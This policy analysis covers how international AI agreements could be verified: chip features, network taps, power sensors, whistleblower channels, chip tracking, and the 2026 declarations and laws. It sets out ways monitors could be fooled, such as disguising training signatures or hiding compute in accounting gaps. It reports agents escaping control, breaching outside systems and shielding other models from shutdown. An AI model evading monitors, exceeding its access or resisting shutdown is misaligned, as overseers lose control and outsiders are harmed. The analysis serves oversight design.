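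Baker also observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting only research reactors, and states accepted more as they got used to having inspectors around. An AI agreement could also start small, with rules that are easy to extend. But the biggest improvement in nuclear inspections came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and governments had time to learn from that failure because a war had stopped the programme before it succeeded. If the first serious failure of an AI agreement were an agent whose weights had already spread, governments might not have the same chance to correct their mistakes.

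## Engineering studies of how compliance could be checked

Most of the equipment that AI inspectors would need exists only as designs or laboratory prototypes, whereas nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their scales, seals and cameras. In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described what the AI equipment might be, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. Baker also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear inspections.

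### Four tasks and six layers

The team started from a framework used by the IAEA and divided the inspectors' job into four tasks. Quay's developer, for example, declared that it trained the port agent on 20,000 chips over four months. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

1. the declaration is accurate, so the developer really did train Quay with the data and code it named
2. Quay has the properties that the agreement requires, such as stopping when told to
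3. the declared data centre did no other large job in those four months
4. the developer has no other large data centre.

If all four statements are true, the developer cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. But a cheat only has to get past one check and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation with three of the checks and a 40% chance with the fourth, they would catch a well-informed cheat about 40% of the time.

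Baker and colleagues therefore want several layers of checks, each of which could eventually cover all four tasks. If three layers each independently missed 30% of violations, about 3% would get past all three. The table compares the six layers they propose.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | Readiness | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The code and data that a chip runs | Chips whose security both sides trust, perhaps millions of replacements | Commercial versions exist but are probably hackable | Locking a rival's chips |
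| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a site | Devices that both sides have examined; for full coverage, redesigned hardware | Designs and simulations | Theft of secrets, sabotage |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Sensors on chips or racks, and trusted computers for the analysis | Laboratory tests on single chips | Theft of secrets, sabotage |
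| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Regular private contact with staff, protection and rewards | Could start soon | Fishing for trade secrets |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | Access to staff and an agreed list of questions | Could start soon | Pressure on staff, lie-detection technology |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers and human sources | Capable intelligence agencies | Already in use | Spying for other purposes |

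The technical layers of verification require a place where inspectors can examine secrets without leaking them. To check a declaration, inspectors could rerun random parts of the training and see whether they get roughly the same results, but they would need the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the machines and protect them from tampering, while the developer's side would control the building and everything that leaves it. Inspectors could then examine a whole model there but take out little more than a "pass" or "fail" result.

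A fixed set of tests would suit this arrangement best, but people testing for shutdown resistance usually want to follow up on what they find. An AI auditor could do that, and the inspectors could erase its memory afterwards. They would first have to make sure the auditor would not protect other models from shutdown, as AI agents reportedly did in some of the earlier experiments.

### Security features in chips

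Many computer chips have a feature called secure boot, which can stop them from starting with unapproved system software. Some AI chips also offer Confidential Computing, which lets several parties combine encrypted data in a program they have all approved, without seeing each other's data. With both features, a chip could issue a signed certificate identifying the code and data used to produce a model. Baker and colleagues expect chip features to give the clearest view of what a developer is doing, because every other layer of verification relies on inference from outside the chip.

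The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But such a test is much easier than an inspection that a government wants to obstruct, because the developer wants the test to succeed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities newly discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

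Checking the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips, is another problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the versions of Confidential Computing on current AI chips don't yet support jobs that use several chips at once, although Nvidia has suggested adding this.

Chip features could also enforce an agreement. If chips needed regular digital licences to keep working, a hidden data centre would soon be useless. But whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the owner could issue the licences while inspectors watched without a veto. Governments would accept that more easily, but nobody else could stop a dangerous system.

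### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) instead propose a gateway at the edge of the data centre, which operators could add to existing sites.

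The gateway computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The developer keeps the data, but the inspectors can later pick any hash and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

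The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. A simple optical splitter gives each side its own copy of the signals, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side performs half of the process that generates them, so neither can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much, though other researchers have built similar equipment that works at this speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the data centre, but it would not directly prevent the computing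 itself. It works only if inspectors can be sure that the site has no other connection to the outside world.

### Accounting for three months of computing

The third task, ruling out other large jobs at a declared site, resembles bookkeeping. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. At a peak of 990 trillion operations a second per chip, the site performs

10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

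A single training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would be about 3% of this total. To rule out one hidden run, inspectors therefore have to account for the site's computing to within about 3%, or 0.3% at a site with 100,000 chips.

One method Baker and colleagues describe compares the time a developer's chips were busy with the time the declared work should have taken. If the developer had hidden a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the declared work would seem to have run at 38.7% of peak speed instead of 40%. Inspectors would notice only if they knew the achievable speed to within 1.3 percentage points. This is demanding because both software and hardware affect the speed. While training Llama 3, Meta found that its throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

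Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that it works poorly, because the energy an operation takes depends heavily on the type of arithmetic and the data. They calculated that an inspector who had a perfect power meter and knew which number format the declared work used could still miss hidden computing equal to as much as 116% of the chip's peak capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do simpler arithmetic faster. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but they showed experimentally that at least 41% was possible.

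The limit fell to 5.9% when they assumed that inspectors could also observe the chip's operating speed, rerun the declared work on similar hardware, and rely on some assumptions about the hidden work. No method of observing the speed is ready for such inspections. If H100s behaved like A100s, even 5.9% would amount to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example, more than four times the training ban's threshold. Baker's follow-up therefore weakens the case for one version of a layer that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025.

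### Recognising training from its electrical signature

Electrical measurements are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats the same sequence of steps, including an update of the model's parameters that doesn't occur in inference. This leaves a recognisable pattern in the current.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training. When a disguise was new to the software, it detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth.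 Adding a rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so there was no need to anticipate disguises. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

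If the monitor had the same false-alarm rate on each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. If someone corrupts them, it can miss hidden training without giving any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who kept changing how they disguised the training in response to the monitor.

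Baker and colleagues warn that precise measurements might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers detecting the rhythm of training with a meter on the whole facility's power supply, which would be much cheaper. Inspectors could install it more easily, but they would have to pick out that rhythm from the combined power use of everything on the site.

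### What employees and spies could add

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. If 50 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only ten people know, the chance is 18%.

An anonymous website might not protect a whistleblower from an authoritarian government, which could watch its engineers' homes and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors open offices near AI companies, and that the companies regularly send employees there for private meetings. If all employees attend, whistleblowers won't attract suspicion by going. The inspectors could show employees parts of the company's declarations and ask whether they are true. An engineer who knows nothing about a secret project might still recognise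 that a declared training run never took place.

Interviews work in a similar way, except that the interviewee may reveal something by accident. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them. To protect trade secrets, both sides could agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, and the company could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had gone further.

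Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission, and they have often told nuclear inspectors where to look. The United States and China could each monitor the other this way, but a third country might have to trust one of them.

These three layers could begin while engineers were still building the technical ones. They would also make the technical checks harder to evade, because tampering with chips or sensors usually takes several people. But as AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer employees will know enough to report anything.

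### Finding undeclared data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a verification system to fail. If no one tries to hide them, most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found, mainly by satellite, because their cooling equipment is large. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 can fit in a shipping container. If the owner actively hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

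Satellites might well miss a site with 1,000 H100s, which could train a banned model every month. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

Records of chip sales could help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The two researchers think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish where the chip is, and Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the total.

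New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, the number of missing chips would stop growing, and those already missing would gradually become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10,000 is based on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

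### Which agreements governments could verify

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement these methods could support. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. The table gives their ratings.

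| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

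Checking compliance in data centres would require new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run confidential checks. The prospects are much worse for mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons. Inspectors can seal a data centre and return a month later, but a drone moves around and may be destroyed. It could also lose its military value if a rival learned how it worked, so an army is unlikely to let that rival attach a monitoring device to it. Agents that control weapons are therefore among the hardest to include in an agreement, although they may also be among the most dangerous to lose control of.

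More than a year later, serious effort has barely begun. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson used single chips, and Cankaya and colleagues still need to build their gateway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audits of AI companies. It defines four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Rivals that signed a treaty would presumably want something close to the top level, since each would worry that the other was lying. Miles Brundage is also an author of the reports by Baker and Harack, so the agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem.

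### What reaches individual agents

Most of these methods would miss an agent running on a few machines, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even without large-scale use.

A 3% accounting error at a site with 10,000 chips is 300 chips. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large inference cluster can produce 2,000 word fragments a second. If an agent needed 50 a second, those 300 chips could run 12,000 agents. Inspectors could meet the accounting standard for training and still miss all of them. Sensors that recognise training wouldn't detect them either, because a running agent looks like any other inference.

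According to Baker and colleagues, two of the layers might cover small deployments. Security features could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips could run them, and network taps could help confirm that the weights stayed where they should. If both worked, inspectors could know about every copy of Quay, including one on a single machine. The gateway might also record what Quay did, since its bookings and payments would have to leave the data centre. None of this applies to Bollard, because anyone can download its weights and run them on ordinary chips.

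Agent identifiers and activity logs could partly help inspectors check compliance without knowing how many chips an agent uses, because they track the agent rather than the hardware. An identifier, ideally one that is hard to forge, lets a website or supplier see which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. A log records what the agent did, when, and on whose behalf.

Identifiers would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, when the company spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it. But an agent that has broken out of its developer's control may not identify itself. Identifiers might help more if banks, ports and suppliers refused to deal with any agent that lacked a valid one, which would make it harder for undeclared agents to do business. That is a long way off, since few of the products in the AI Agent Index published a stable identifier.

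Logs have to come from the systems that an agent uses, since a misbehaving agent might falsify its own. A port could record every instruction that the agent Quay sent to the port's cranes and payment system, and send hashes of the records to an inspector each day. The hashes would not reveal the port's commercial secrets, but an inspector who later asked for the records could use them to check whether the port had changed anything.

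Random checks are less effective for agents than for data centres, because a single action may be all that matters. If a port's log contains a million actions and one entry is false, checking 3,200 entries at random gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the most dangerous types of action, such as large payments, new administrator accounts and changes to safety software. Banks and software suppliers would have their own records of these actions, which inspectors could compare with the port's log.

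Logs could also help when an inspection goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If Quay's certificate lapsed, the log would show whether Quay had kept working without a new one.

The ports that use Bollard could keep the same kinds of records, because they control their own cranes and payment systems. A regulator could make this a condition of their licences. The authorities could use the records to find out which ports were running Bollard and whom to call in an emergency, but not to switch off any copies. If a port ran Bollard in secret, a haulage firm might be the first to notice, from bookings that arrived without an identifier.

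## What governments have agreed to so far

No government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors install any of this equipment. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, officials held six sets of talks or issued declarations on keeping advanced AI under control. None of them requires a state to admit inspectors or a company to hold back a system. The only legally binding duties are in national or European law.

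At the United Nations General Assembly in September, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Their statements are a weaker guide to the prospects for a monitoring agreement than what they have accepted since then.

### The United States and China

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, with AI in seventh place. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The American statement uses President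 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and in it the next exchange is due "by" November rather than "in" November, as in the Chinese text.

Neither statement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or names the officials who would answer. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The channel may become more useful, because economic officials had discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats in New York before the summit (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The two armed forces also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

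Participants in RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI wanted a channel like this in place before any crisis. But governments can use it to share only what they know. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could have called Washington at once. Washington would have had no information to give until OpenAI worked out, about a week later, that the agents were its own.

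Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI. Despite Xi's statement, a Chinese official who shared these suspicions would probably see a request for inspections as another attempt to hold China back.

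Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

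Other accounts do not settle which version is right. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Only one party has described the promise, and it has given two versions, so an inspector would have nothing to check.

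Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own.

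Plans to track every advanced chip depend on there being few manufacturers. If China built a complete chip supply chain of its own, inspectors would need access to its factories as well, which could make verification harder.

### Two declarations without the superpowers

Countries with less at stake in the AI race have gone further in their public statements. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Australia, whose prime minister's office had just learned of the Medicare breach. The United States and China did not sign.

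The signatories mention AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems. They ask companies to write safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Calling a test mandatory is odd when the company writes the protocol, and the signatories do not say what should happen to a model that fails. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents.

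Their last request, that UN members should "explore creating" an international institution, is the closest any group of governments has come to the researchers' proposals. The institution could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. Even if it existed, the developer could release the system before the states met.

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Unlike with the September call, AI companies signed it alongside governments. Early lists of signatories varied. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each. Both include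 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, China and the United States were missing, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

Under the Paris Call, developers commit to building "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model operations "within their control", whether in training, internal use or public products. Covering internal use is valuable because the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both began with agents inside OpenAI. The commitment is limited to operations the developer controls, so it covers an agent like Quay, which runs on its developer's servers, but not Bollard, whose copies belong to the ports.

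A developer may also have a shutdown mechanism and not use it. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about their agents and let the test continue. The signatories did not agree on when a developer must shut a system down, or on a test to show that the shutdown mechanism works.

The wording on outside testing is loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that admits no outside testers today could continue to admit none and still claim to have complied. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, together with independent evaluation. That promise could be significant in Europe, but it adds little in a country whose authorities have set no standards.

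The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about incidents, and they set no deadline and name no recipient. Besides serious cyber incidents, they want to hear about "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. This category is a useful addition because it would cover OpenAI's wiki case, which fitted none of the European code's categories.

Two of the promises are more definite. Governments have agreed to offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels, which Baker and colleagues listed among the few layers of verification that could start soon. They have also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If those results included shutdown tests, outsiders could see whether two laboratories had tested the same thing.

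The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. In a video message two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, and that accepting the principles should be a condition of access to markets. If the European Union adopted that condition, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign. But the promises are loose, so the condition would achieve more if governments tightened the text first.

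### What the companies want

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to go at full speed, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The signatures in Paris roughly match these positions. Anthropic and OpenAI signed and Meta did not, although SpaceX was also absent from the early lists of signatories.

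A company can more easily support a slowdown that applies to everyone than slow down alone. Amodei and Altman may be sincere and also have a commercial reason to prefer common rules. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would presumably lose orders in a slowdown.

The American government has so far relied on companies to restrain themselves. In September, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. AFP thinks that US regulators are unlikely to intervene, and that international regulation of AI is very unlikely while the two leading powers compete.

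### Bridgetown and the smaller states

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, sought a more inclusive approach. He and the Barbadian government hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, five weeks before the end of his term. At its close, he asked UN members to create a common framework for managing AI risks.

Guterres's quoted requests differ in scope. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), a reprint from the UN's own news service, quotes him urging states to "begin discussions", while AFP quotes him asking them to develop the framework "within the next year". Governments could easily begin discussions within a year, but finishing them would be much harder. Guterres will not be in office to press them to finish, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

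The multilateral framework Guterres called for would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

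Near misses could be the most valuable part. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of their internal server about a week before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A rule would have covered that discovery only if it included near misses as well as actual damage.

Guterres told the summit that AI models should not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Following this principle would mean delaying models whenever testing fell behind, but he did not propose a body with the power to impose delays. The next day, he asked the Security Council for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He also argued that governments should hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is a demanding standard, because aviation and medicines regulators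 can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mostly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

Smaller states want more say in an agreement, as most have had little so far. In July, 111 countries joined a discussion on AI for the first time, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Smaller states also have their own safety reasons for wanting to run tests. A UN scientific panel reported that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An agent that stops reliably when told to in English may be less reliable in Barbadian Creole, and a laboratory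 in California might never test for this.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in an interview that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She argued that being able to stop using a model "has to be a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would work for an agent that Barbados had bought and that ran on the seller's servers. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from abroad, because cutting off Barbados's access to the model would not cut off the attacker's. Using the switch could also harm Barbados if its hospitals or ports had come to depend on the model. The compensation Mottley demands might do more to prevent the attack, because it would give the company a financial reason to supervise its agents. The signatories in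 Paris recognised a need to clarify who is responsible when harm crosses borders, but did not say who should pay.

An AI treaty could offer smaller states computing power and training for local testers in return for declarations and inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with civilian nuclear power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. Wider access would help these countries, but it would also increase the number of places inspectors might have to check.

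### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

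Guterres had called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. Three days after the Geneva decision, he again asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The American position in Geneva also helps clarify Bessent's remarks about Shenzhen. The Trump administration seems willing to endorse human control as a principle, but not to accept a legal duty that others could check.

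If the experts in Geneva finish on time, governments will have taken 15 years to reach a draft on a single class of system. To agree on a framework for all advanced AI within one year, they would have to work with far more urgency or include much less in it.

### Duties that are already law

The EU's AI Act is one of two existing laws that require AI developers to report incidents to a public authority. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. This lets the Commission hold a system back, but only within the European market.

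California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
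- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Neither the Medicare breach nor the Hugging Face breach is known to have hurt anyone, so only the last kind could apply. The developer would be the first to judge whether its model had been deceptive and whether the risk had risen enough to require a report. A company could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report either breach to California. SB 53 also does not let the state stop a release.

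Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to the hold in the researchers' proposals because it would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal systems before release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

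| Text | Legal force | What developers or states must report | Who checks | Power to hold back a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September | None | Nothing; it asks for shared reports of serious incidents | Independent evaluators, if companies admit them | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel, September | None | AI incidents, without a definition | Nobody | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | None | Model capabilities and known risks; incident sharing has no deadline | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None; developers promise a means of shutdown |
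| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | None | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Geneva talks, 21 November | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | None; a request | Serious incidents and near misses | Independent oversight | None proposed |
| EU AI Act | Law | Serious incidents | The AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | State officials, who rely largely on developers' reports | None |
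| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Depends on the bill | A new federal regulator | Yes, if Congress passes them |

National reporting duties like these would largely determine how well the channel between Washington and Beijing works. If Congress passes none of the three proposals, federal officials may learn of an incident at an American company only when the company reports it voluntarily, or when California or the European Commission passes on a report. A treaty could address this by requiring each country to adopt a reporting law before joining.

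## Whether monitoring would delay deployment

Most of what governments have signed or asked for since September concerns information: test results, incident reports and a channel for warnings. Information alone does not delay deployment, and an agreement will delay a dangerous system only if someone finds the problem before deployment, a rule makes deployment depend on that finding, and someone can force the developer to wait.

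### Where the chain breaks

Each of these conditions was unmet in a case described earlier. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach weeks after it happened, too late to prevent anything. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff understood an alert about the ExploitGym agents, but no rule required them to stop the test. In North Korea, inspectors found the evidence and a treaty banned the weapons, but nobody could make the government comply.

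Better testing can't make up for a weak rule, because the agreement stops a dangerous system only when testing, coverage and enforcement all work. Suppose testers find a dangerous fault in time in 60% of cases, the rule covers 70% of dangerous systems, and the authorities enforce 80% of holds. Multiplying these rates, the agreement stops about 34% of dangerous systems. Perfect testing would raise this only to 56%.

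To delay deployment, a hold also has to last longer than the developer would have waited anyway. If Quay's developer needs two months to sign up ports, a three-month evaluation that starts on the same day delays the agent by one month.

A rule that covers only public release would not stop Quay's developer from using the agent internally. For very dangerous models, even a rule that covered internal use might come too late. Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher, points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, which makes it harder to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett concludes that governments would most likely have to prevent the training of such models. For a less dangerous agent like Quay, a check before the engineers start using it would probably be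 enough.

### What rivals do with the information

Monitoring without a hold could make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

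If every team's ability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The table applies the formulas to two teams. Each team's ability varies randomly between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum ability 1 | Enmity 0.5, maximum ability 1 | Enmity 1, maximum ability 2 |
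|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the table's top row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about their own abilities, so sharing test scores would probably move them from the middle row to the bottom one. Sharing scores reduces the danger when rivalry is mild, but can increase it when rivalry is bitter. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the table rises to 80%.

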